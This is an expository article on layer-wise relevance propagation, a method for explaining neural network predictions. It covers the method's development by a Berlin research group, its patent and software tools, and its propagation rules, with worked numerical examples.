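# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the Berlin school of explainable AI and its extension to transformers

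## What does it mean to explain a single prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual decisions of neural networks. It divides the score behind a decision among the parts of the input, so that each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence receives a positive or negative share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and later work extended it to language models.

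LRP belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the academic field that builds methods for explaining model decisions to people. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, give medical diagnosis as a case where such explanations matter, because a model can rely on image flaws unrelated to the disease and an explanation can reveal this before anyone is harmed. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, and the name also refers to the community that formed around that aim. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

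### Two networks and the words for their parts

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. A network that sorts photographs into categories such as "boat" takes the brightness of every pixel as its input. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

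Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer computes its activations from the pixels, the next layer from the activations of the first, and so on up to an output layer with one neuron per category. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on labelled photographs. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activations differ from one photograph to the next.

The output neuron for "boat" produces a raw score called the logit. A higher logit means the network has detected more evidence for a boat. The softmax function then turns the logits of all categories into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations often address the logit, as *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) does for a picture of boats. Probabilities are more awkward to explain, since the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the logit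 for "car" fell.

A next-word predictor does the same kind of arithmetic on text. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In the usual design, described by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer adds updates to these lists, partly by moving information between positions (the attention mechanism). The final list at the last position yields one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Given "Once upon a", a competent predictor assigns "time" a high logit, and an explanation divides that logit among the three words before it. When the word to be explained is split into several tokens, researchers must choose what to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for instance, uses the logit of the first token.

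The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope measures how fast the output would change if that input alone changed by a tiny amount. A computer obtains all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which training requires anyway, so gradients take almost no extra computation.

### Three answers to one question

One way to explain a prediction is to work out which parts of the input account for the output, and by how much. Bach and colleagues do this separately for each image. They aim to give every pixel a score, which is positive if the pixel counts as evidence for the category and negative if it counts against it. The set of scores is called an attribution, and a picture of the scores laid over the input is called a heatmap. Attributions can also be computed for inputs other than images. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns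 with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognize 57 people by their walk, using joint angles and the forces of their feet on the ground. In one person's attribution, the stretching of the ankle just before the foot leaves the floor stood out.

However, "account for" is vague, as a one-line arithmetic model shows. Let y = 3a − 2b, with a = b = 1, so y = 1.

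One answer is sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. It is given by the slopes, 3 for a and −2 for b. Another is contribution, the term each input adds to the output, which is also 3 for a and −2 for b. The two answers agree here only because both inputs equal 1. If a were 2, y would be 4, and the contribution of a would double to 6 while its slope remained 3. The third answer is intervention, which sets an input to zero and subtracts the new output from the original. At the original values, setting a to zero lowers y from 1 to −2, an effect of 3, and setting b to zero raises y from 1 to 3, an effect of −2. In a linear model like this one, the effect of setting an input to zero always equals its contribution.

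Slopes and contributions can rank the inputs in opposite order. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine two investments whose combined value after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. The second has the larger slope, so an investor should put the next dollar there. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as 1,000). *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a test of such methods for the geosciences, points out that the units differ too, since a slope is an amount of output per unit of input and a contribution is an amount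 of output.

Contribution looks like the natural choice for explaining a decision already made. Montavon and colleagues use handwritten digits to argue against slopes for this purpose. Their version of sensitivity analysis squares each slope, and the squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to the score. For an image of a 3, the resulting heatmap shows which pixels would make the digit more or less of a 3 if changed, rather than which pixels make it a 3.

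Contribution has its own weakness because it depends on where zero lies. Suppose we measure a from a new origin, so that the old value 1 becomes 0. The model becomes y = 3a + 3 − 2b and always gives the same output as before, but the contribution of a drops from 3 to 0, and the constant now accounts for that 3. Black pixels and temperatures in Celsius raise the same problem. A contribution is always relative to some reference input, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

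An input's contribution to the output also doesn't show where the information lies in the data. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with two inputs, one containing the quantity of interest plus a disturbance and the other containing only the disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, so the second input gets a weight of −1 and a corresponding contribution, although by itself it carries no information about the quantity of interest. Kindermans and colleagues criticize LRP on these grounds, because its basic form passes the disturbance into the heatmap. The objection matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but the subtraction is part of any explanation of what the model did.

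### What a ReLU does to the three answers

If the same sum passes through a ReLU, the model becomes y = ReLU(3a − 2b). At a = 1 and b = 1 the sum is positive, so the output is still 1, and the slopes and the terms inside the neuron are still 3 and −2. Setting a to zero lowers the sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by only 1, compared with 3 in the linear model. Setting b to zero while a stays at 1 raises the output by 2, so b's effect is still −2. The two effects, 1 and −2, add up to −1, but the output they are supposed to explain is 1.

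Slopes instead fail where a function rises and then goes flat, a problem that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) points out. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 0 at x = 0 and 1 from x = 1 upwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, and so is the slope times the input, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

Intervention also goes wrong when that function has two inputs, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). With a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at its maximum. The output falls only when both are set to zero. Two redundant clues in a photograph, such as a hull and a sail, could each look irrelevant on this test.

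Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a network that classified handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels in an image of a zero by the effect of blanking each one alone, and ranked them again by integrated gradients, a method that averages the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. Then they deleted pixels in each order. The one-at-a-time ranking lowered the network's score faster at first, but after about 20 deletions integrated gradients had lowered it more. They also proved a limit on the methods they compared, which included one version of LRP. The scores these methods assign to inputs can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per input can't record how inputs work together.

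Interventions also have practical problems. For images, the usual procedure is to cover a patch with grey and measure the drop in the score. Ancona and colleagues found that the heatmap changed with the size of the patch and focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. The network must run again for every patch, which can take hours for a single image. The score may also react to the grey square itself, since photographs don't normally contain one. For text, Ferrando and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that deletes a token and records the change in probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's place in the sentence but treats its value as unknown, which avoids having to pick a substitute.

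In a deep network, contribution is the hardest of the three to define. The output is no longer a sum with one term per pixel, because each pixel feeds many neurons, whose activations feed many more. A common shortcut, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up to the output for ReLU networks without biases. But depth makes the slopes erratic, which makes the products noisy too. When Samek and colleagues ran a well-known image network on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated far more than the score itself.

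### The answer that LRP gives

LRP explains a prediction by contribution, working one layer at a time. It starts with the output score, say the logit of "boat", and treats it as the relevance of the output neuron. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below according to what each contributed to the sum, and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the pixels or tokens. The formula for each division is called a propagation rule, and different types of layer need different rules. All the rules must satisfy conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, so the pixels' shares sum to the score, f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. The procedure can start from any category, and *What is relevant in a text document?* uses this to compute how much each input counts for or against each possible topic.

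Going layer by layer helps because each step involves only a neuron and its direct inputs, so each input's term in the sum can be read off. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which uses a related decomposition, illustrates how shares combine across steps. In its example, two intermediate representations add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 5 + 1 = 6.

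Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the relevance. In the model y = 3a − 2b with a = b = 1, the shares 3 and −2 add up to the output, but so do 0.6 and 0.4, which divide the output by the size of each term and ignore its sign. The second division would show b as supporting the output, although b lowers it. Bach and colleagues discuss a counterexample of this kind and reject it as unrealistic for most classification problems. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

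## Who developed relevance propagation in Berlin, and how did the group grow?

LRP grew out of a research group that had mostly studied kernel methods. Klaus-Robert Müller, who holds the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin, was known for his work on them. A kernel method classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training examples. It measures the input's similarity to each example with a function called the kernel, then computes a weighted sum of the similarities, using learned weights. The best-known classifier of this type is the support vector machine (SVM). Its formula is short, but it doesn't show which input features mattered, because each feature affects the score through many comparisons at once.

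Müller's group worked on this problem several years before LRP. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed a procedure for explaining individual decisions of any classification method. Five of the six authors had posts at TU Berlin. In their view, only decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, could already explain such decisions. Their procedure used the classifier's gradients at a given data point, so it measured how sensitive the classifier's output was to small changes in the input.

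Bach and colleagues took a different approach in the LRP paper. They wanted to explain what separates an input from the state where the classifier is undecided and its score is zero. The slopes at the input are a poor guide to that state, since following them uphill or downhill may lead to a local peak or trough on the same side of the decision boundary.

### The 2015 paper

The journal PLOS ONE published the LRP paper on 10 July 2015. Sebastian Bach, who later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Wojciech Samek worked at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in Berlin. Grégoire Montavon and Müller were at TU Berlin, and Frederick Klauschen was at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Alexander Binder was at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

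They set out to solve a problem in image classification. A classifier that only answers yes or no is of limited use to someone who wants to know where an object is in the picture or how it is structured. They wanted a method that would work on an already trained classifier and need only labels for whole images, without requiring anyone to mark individual pixels or segment the image first.

The paper covers neural networks and bag-of-words models, the two families of image classifier in wide use in 2015. Bag-of-words models were usually combined with an SVM. Bach and colleagues still saw a place for them because, in their experience, they did well with few training images, where neural networks risked overfitting.

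A bag-of-words model first describes many small patches of the image, for instance by their texture. It then matches the patches to a fixed vocabulary of typical patterns, called "visual words", and summarizes the image by how strongly each word occurs. The SVM computes its score from this summary alone. The explanation follows these stages in reverse, from the score to the visual words, then to the patches, and finally to the pixels.

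Suppose, for example, that the kernel compares two images by adding up the smaller of their two counts for each visual word. The new image contains word A four times and word B once. A stored photograph of a bicycle contains A three times and B twice, so the similarity is 3 + 1 = 4. A stored photograph without a bicycle contains A once and B five times, so the similarity is 1 + 1 = 2. If the learned weights are 1 for the first photograph and −0.5 for the second, the bicycle score is 4 − 1 = 3. Because the kernel is a sum over words, the score splits exactly into 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 from A and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from B. The four patches that matched A equally well receive 0.625 each, and each patch spreads its share evenly over the pixels it covers.

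This exact split works only for kernels that are sums over individual words. For other smooth kernels, Bach and colleagues use a linear approximation of the score around a point where it is zero, so the shares add up to the score only approximately. They did not need that approximation for neural networks. They tested the framework on photographs from a public competition, artificial images of geometric shapes, and handwritten digits, and also applied it to a ready-made network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

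### Was it the first systematic method?

*Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD about ten years of work on LRP, presents the method as the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the group's Samek, Montavon and colleagues place LRP in a family of "decomposition approaches", which divide the value of a prediction among the input variables. They list two earlier methods in this family. Brett Poulin and colleagues published a visual explanation of evidence for additive classifiers in 2006, and Will Landecker and colleagues published a method for interpreting individual classifications of hierarchical networks in 2013. Landecker's method is close to LRP in both its aim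 and the kind of model it addresses.

Bach and colleagues name further predecessors. One method worked backward layer by layer through convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but it reconstructed the input pattern instead of dividing up the score. Another split the score of a bag-of-words classifier exactly, but only for one kernel. They also write that decomposing a linear model is not new. Six years earlier, Baehrens and colleagues, from Müller's group, had offered a procedure for explaining any classifier.

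The 2015 method was new in combining a conserved total with a procedure general enough for many kinds of network and for kernel machines. The inventors made a similarly limited claim in their patent application. The text held by the Canadian Intellectual Property Office describes the aim as a method that applies to a broader set of networks or needs less computation, which implies that other methods already existed.

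### People and institutions

Most of the papers have authors from both main institutions, but some specialization is visible. Montavon, at TU Berlin, was first author of the theoretical paper on deep Taylor decomposition. At HHI, Lapuschkin was first author of the first software package, and Leila Arras was first author of the work on text.

BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, came later and belongs to TU Berlin. Müller is its co-director and Samek is a fellow. Samek also heads the artificial intelligence department at HHI and is a professor at TU Berlin, so the three institutions now share staff as well as projects. When BIFOLD announced concept relevance propagation (CRP), a later extension of LRP, it named Samek, Lapuschkin and Thomas Wiegand as the scientists behind the method. All three worked at HHI, and two also belonged to BIFOLD. The German research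 ministry, the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the European Union have funded research by the group.

Members also took posts elsewhere. Binder was still in Singapore in 2016 and later held a position at the University of Oslo. That position probably explains why Fraunhofer HHI's page on the method, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, credits its invention to HHI, TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, although no author gave an Oslo address in 2015. Müller has held affiliations with Korea University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken alongside his chair in Berlin.

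### Tutorials, a book and software

Within about a year of publishing LRP, the group had applied it well beyond photographs of objects. Samek and colleagues' 2016 paper mentions text documents, brain recordings (EEG), and faces that a network had rated for age, happiness and attractiveness. HHI lists later extensions to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels.

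Samek and Müller of the group also taught the method, in a half-day course at a German conference on pattern recognition in 2017. Their slides, *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), give several reasons for wanting explanations: checking that a classifier works as intended, improving it, learning from it, doing science with it, and complying with the law. One example compares two programs that sort newsgroup messages by topic, a neural network with 80.19 percent accuracy and an SVM with 80.10 percent. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the two rely on the same words, but LRP could be applied to both, so the presenters could compare the most relevant words.

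The same slides advertised a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, titled "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?". In 2019 Springer published a book that reused most of that title, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, edited by Samek, Montavon, Müller, Lars Kai Hansen and Andrea Vedaldi. Vedaldi had helped develop one of the gradient-based methods that the Berlin group had been comparing with LRP, so by then the group's collaborators included researchers with rival techniques.

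Software let people use the method without reading the derivations. In *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) released code for networks built with Caffe, then a common software framework, and simpler Matlab and Python versions for learning how the algorithm works. The iNNvestigate library followed, offering many attribution methods through one interface. Another developer based a PyTorch version of LRP on iNNvestigate, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Quantus, another package from the same circle, measures the quality of explanations instead of producing them.

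Zennit became the group's main tool for PyTorch. It applies LRP's rules during the backward pass in place of the usual gradient computation, and users can assign a different rule to each type of layer. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced it with two companion programs, CoRelAy, which analyses explanations across a whole dataset, and ViRelAy, which displays the results. The journal version, by Anders, Neumann and colleagues, appeared in PLOS ONE in 2026.

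LXT is the corresponding package for transformers, the networks behind current language models. It supports several open model families, including LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, its page on the Python package index PyPI. The developers warn there that attribution with Qwen 3 is skewed toward the first token.

### Use in the sciences

Many researchers prefer linear models because they can read each measurement's contribution off the formula, as Horst and colleagues explain in their study of walking. Scientists therefore had a particular reason to be interested in LRP, which is meant to give the same kind of account for nonlinear models. In the walking study, LRP singled out the movement of one person's ankle, which other researchers can examine with ordinary measurements.

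The second application is medical imaging, where a network had learned to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using quantitative MRI scans. BIFOLD reports that CRP let researchers visualize the features behind the network's decisions and match them to brain regions that the disease is already known to affect. The match makes it less likely that the network was relying on an artifact of the scanner or the dataset, though it adds little to what doctors already knew about Alzheimer's.

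Pathologists have a related use for heatmaps. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, networks sorted tissue images into two classes, and LRP then gave every pixel a relevance score, scaled to between −1 and 1. A specialist can compare this heatmap with the cells visible under the microscope, which a single label for the whole image does not allow. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin researchers have also used explanations in quantum chemistry and history.

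### The group's account of its own history

BIFOLD's anniversary article divides the research into three periods. From 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions, and the article calls LRP the central achievement of this period. From 2018 to 2023, they studied the model itself and the concepts it had learned, using CRP and a related method for separating relevant directions inside a network. Since 2023, the aim has been to understand whole systems, component by component. Samek compares this task to aircraft engineering. An Airbus A340-600 has over four million parts, he says, and engineers must document what each one does, while the function of most neurons remains unknown. The group's tool for this third period is SemanticLens.

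The periods in this scheme describe shifts in emphasis better than they describe separate lines of research. The scheme starts in 2012, when deep learning took off, and so leaves out the work of Baehrens and colleagues. Interest in whole models also began before 2018. In 2016, Samek and colleagues used many heatmaps together to compare two image networks, and found that one of them, GoogleNet, focused more on animals' faces. Samek and Müller gave part of their 2017 course to "interpreting models", which included finding the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron.

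### Patent and licences

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, HHI's parent organization, and TU Berlin jointly filed an international patent application for LRP on 20 March 2015, sixteen weeks before the paper came out. The US version, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2018), *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks*, lists all of the paper's six authors except Klauschen as inventors.

The patent application's first claim is broad, covering any apparatus that uses a distribution function to pass a score derived from a network's output back to the inputs, neuron by neuron. Conservation appears only in the second claim, and a later claim allows the total to be off by up to 5 percent. Another claim covers lossy compression that preserves more detail where relevance is high, a natural idea for HHI, where Samek worked in the video coding department. These claims show what the applicants sought,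 and they can be narrowed before a patent office grants them.

The European Patent Office granted a patent, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), and its record dates the granted version to 28 July 2021. The record also lists grants in Canada, China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Brazil, but only an application in the United States.

The code licences are separate from the patent, but the group's own wording blurs the two. According to LXT's package page and documentation, the project has a BSD-3 licence, which "means" that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. But the standard BSD-3 licence permits commercial use and does not mention patents, so any restriction on commercial use has to rest on the patent. Zennit's code appears to be under the GNU Lesser General Public License, judging by the licence files linked from Ecosyste.ms' *Zennit*.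 That licence also permits commercial use on certain conditions. A company could comply with either licence and still need the patent holders' permission in countries where the patent is in force.

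## How is relevance passed back through a network?

An LRP explanation takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The forward pass computes the prediction as usual and stores every neuron's activation. The backward pass divides the chosen output score layer by layer. It usually ends at the pixels or words, but it can stop early to give the relevance of hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output.

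The starting score is usually the logit of the class that the network predicted. When the prediction is wrong, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it can be more useful to start from the correct class, to see what evidence the network detected for it.

The relevance each part of an image receives also depends on which score is passed back. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues explain the class "passenger car" for a photograph that also shows a locomotive. When they start from the logit, both vehicles receive positive relevance. When they start from the log-odds (the logarithm of the class's probability divided by the probability of all other classes combined), the locomotive's relevance becomes negative because the locomotive raises the score of a rival class.

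### Conservation and the basic rule

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Its two hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1, and its output is y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5.

Let Rₖ be the relevance of neuron k, and let Rⱼ←ₖ be the part of it that goes down to neuron j. Bach and colleagues call these parts messages and impose two conditions on them. The messages leaving a neuron must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives:

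Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ  and  Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

Conservation follows at once. Adding up the relevance of the lower layer and adding up the relevance of the upper layer both mean adding up the same messages, so the totals agree. Repeating the argument at every layer gives

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

where the last sum runs over the inputs. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which all the current that flows into a junction flows out again.

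The messages still need a formula. The basic rule, now known as LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron added to its sum, which is the lower neuron's activation a times the connecting weight w:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

In the small network, the output neuron starts with relevance 5. Its sum is 6 from h₁ plus −1 from h₂, so h₁ receives 5 × 6/5 = 6 and h₂ receives 5 × (−1)/5 = −1. One layer down, h₁ got 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it passes relevance 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The sum in h₂ is 2 from x₁ plus −1 from x₂, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. In total, x₁ has relevance 4 − 2 = 2 and x₂ has 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the output's 5.

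The +1 comes from two negative effects in sequence. The second input, x₂, lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the output, so x₂ supports the prediction along that path.

Because the messages stay separate until the last addition, the program can also calculate the relevance that passes through a single hidden neuron. In this example, it is (4, 2) through h₁ and (−2, 1) through h₂. Montavon and colleagues call this filtering and propose it for networks that do several tasks at once, where some neurons are used for one task and others for all of them.

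### Why the basic rule is not enough

When both hidden neurons are active, the small network computes 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂. Its gradient is therefore (1, 3), and multiplying each component by its input gives (2, 3), the same result as LRP-0.

The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues pointed this out in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), and Ancona and colleagues included the equivalence in their comparison of gradient-based methods. The proof in Samek and colleagues' review takes a few lines. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. An active ReLU neuron's activation equals the sum in the denominator of LRP-0, so the two cancel and leave

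cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ

with the sum running over active neurons only. This is the chain rule, by which a computer calculates gradients. In the example, the factor is 1 at the output, (2, −1) at the hidden neurons and (1, 3) at the inputs.

So in these networks LRP-0 adds no information beyond gradient × input, and it shares that method's weakness in deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant within each piece but can jump at the border between pieces, even though the output doesn't. Montavon and colleagues show that a tiny change in the input can therefore reverse the explanation without changing the output. Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. At inputs (1.01, 1), gradient × input assigns the whole output of 1.01 to the first number, and at (1, 1.01) it assigns the whole output to the second.

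In the worst case, the number of such jumps grows exponentially with depth, and the gradient of a deep network can locally resemble white noise. Researchers call this the shattered gradient problem. On a network for handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found that 38 percent of the relevance from gradient × input was negative, far more than the proportion of pixels they considered to be real evidence against the digit.

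### Rules that treat support and opposition differently

The ε-rule makes the smallest change. It adds a small number ε to the denominator of LRP-0, which prevents division by zero when positive and negative terms cancel:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ)) Rₖ

If the sum can be negative, ε must take the same sign so that it doesn't push the denominator towards zero. The added term absorbs some relevance, so the total shrinks. With ε = 1 in the small network, the denominator for h₁ grows from 3 to 4, so h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance. The denominator for the weaker h₂ grows from 1 to 2, so h₂ passes on only half. A large ε is used so that neurons whose inputs nearly cancel lose most of their influence on the heatmap.

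The γ-rule, from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), a chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, gives extra weight to supporting contributions. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if the weight is positive and zero otherwise:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) Rₖ

With γ = 1, all positive weights double. The output neuron's terms become 12 and −1, so h₁ receives 5 × 12/11 ≈ 5.45 and h₂ receives about −0.45. The inputs receive 3.03 and 1.97.

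As γ grows without limit, negative weights lose their effect and the rule approaches the z⁺-rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only. In the small network, h₁ then gets all 5 units of relevance and h₂ gets none, so the inputs receive 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.33 and 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.67.

| Rule | Relevance of h₁, h₂ | Relevance of x₁, x₂ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (= gradient × input) | 6, −1 | 2, 3 | 5 |
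| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 5, −0.83 | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 5.45, −0.45 | 3.03, 1.97 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule | 5, 0 | 3.33, 1.67 | 5 |

LRP-0 ranks x₂ first, while the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule rank x₁ first. All three conserve relevance exactly, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. The order depends on how much weight a rule gives to the path through h₂, where x₁ lowers the output and x₂ raises it. As γ rises from zero, the ranking changes at about 0.21. Intervening on the inputs also doesn't settle the order here, because setting either one to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2.

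The αβ-rule from the 2015 paper sets the balance between support and opposition directly. It sends α times the relevance to the inputs that pushed the neuron up and −β times the relevance to those that pushed it down:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻) Rₖ

The superscripts mark positive and negative terms, and setting α − β = 1 keeps total relevance constant. If activations are never negative, α = 1 and β = 0 give the z⁺-rule. Samek and colleagues noted in 2016 that another method, excitation backprop, uses the same formula.

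Larger values of α and β produce more negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues tried three settings on handwritten digits. With α = 1, the relevance was all positive and spread fairly evenly along the strokes. With α = 2, negative relevance made up 5 percent of the total and marked real flaws, such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, negative relevance rose to 30 percent and appeared in seemingly random places.

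The αβ-rule is also undefined for a neuron with no negative inputs, such as h₁ in the small network. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ receives 10 and h₂ receives −5. The second fraction for h₁ is then zero divided by zero. Montavon and colleagues suggest adding small stabilizing terms to prevent division by zero. With such a term, the β share would vanish, so h₁ would pass on 20 instead of 10, and the relevance of the inputs would sum to 15 instead of 5. A program meant to conserve relevance has to treat such neurons separately.

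Rules that favour support also reduce the noise. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the z⁺-rule assigns (0.51, 0.50) at the inputs (1.01, 1) and (0.50, 0.51) at (1, 1.01), so the explanation changes as little as the input does. When Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten 2 slowly across the image, the relevance from squared slopes changed abruptly, while that from the αβ-rule with α = 2 changed gradually.

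Under the γ-rule, each factor c is still a sum over the neurons above, as in the chain rule, but the altered weights dampen the effect of the negative ones. In the small network, the factors at the inputs are (1.52, 1.97) with γ = 1, compared with a gradient of (1, 3). Samek and colleagues describe the result as a smoothed gradient that leans towards positive values. The γ-rule smooths in one pass through the network, while other methods need many passes because they average the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input.

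Smoothing loses some information. The z⁺-rule can't show evidence against a class, and in the small network it also drops the support that x₂ gives by lowering h₂.

### Biases, pixels and other special cases

Biases complicate conservation. If h₁ had a bias of 1, it would be ReLU(2 + 1 + 1) = 4, and the output would be 7. The usual notation treats the bias as one more input with activation 1. Under LRP-0, h₁ then has relevance 8 and passes 4 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and 2 to the bias. The inputs still end up with 2 and 3, the same as gradient × input, but these sum to 5 instead of 7 because the other 2 went to the bias.

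There are two ways to return that relevance to the inputs. Spreading it evenly, as Bach and colleagues do for a linear classifier, gives (3, 4). Leaving the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs share everything in proportion to their contributions, gives about (3.33, 3.67) under LRP-0. Montavon and colleagues' sample code for the z⁺-rule uses the second approach. They also advise keeping biases at zero or below when designing a network, partly because negative biases leave fewer neurons active, which concentrates the relevance.

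Pixels need their own rule. The γ-rule and the z⁺-rule assume that activations are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but often fails for pixel values that a program has shifted or rescaled. Black pixels with the value 0 would also receive no relevance under LRP-0, however much the network depends on their darkness. The pixel rule, often written zᴮ, uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h:

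Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₘ (xₘwₘⱼ − lₘwₘⱼ⁺ − hₘwₘⱼ⁻)) Rⱼ

When the weight is positive, the numerator of the formula is w(x − l), which measures the pixel's distance from black. When the weight is negative, the numerator is w(x − h), which measures the distance from white and is never negative. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −1 counts as 1, because its darkness helped to activate the neuron. For inputs without fixed limits, the w²-rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. Both rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind several of the other rules.

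Pooling and batch normalization layers are easier to handle. Average pooling, which replaces a group of activations with their mean, is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, so the neuron that produced it can receive all the relevance. After training, batch normalization rescales activations by fixed amounts, so users usually merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

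Relevance is harder to pass back when a network multiplies activations. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network, multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Researchers have proposed three ways to divide the relevance of the product: all of it to the signal, half to each factor, or shares in proportion to the two activations. Arras and colleagues compared these on standard LSTMs and found that giving all the relevance to the signal worked clearly best, according to the chapter by Samek and colleagues. The rationale is that a gate acts like a weight, and weights receive no relevance. Transformers also multiply activations, so their rules have to address the same problem.

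The chapter tests the signal-takes-all rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The researchers counted how often each word ranked among the three most relevant in a question. For counting questions, the top words included "what", "how" and "many" with LRP, and "things", "objects" and "the" with gradient × input. Gradient × input also tended to rank the last words of a question highly, probably because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through many steps. The words ranked highly by LRP make more sense to a reader, although a network could in principle have relied on the others.

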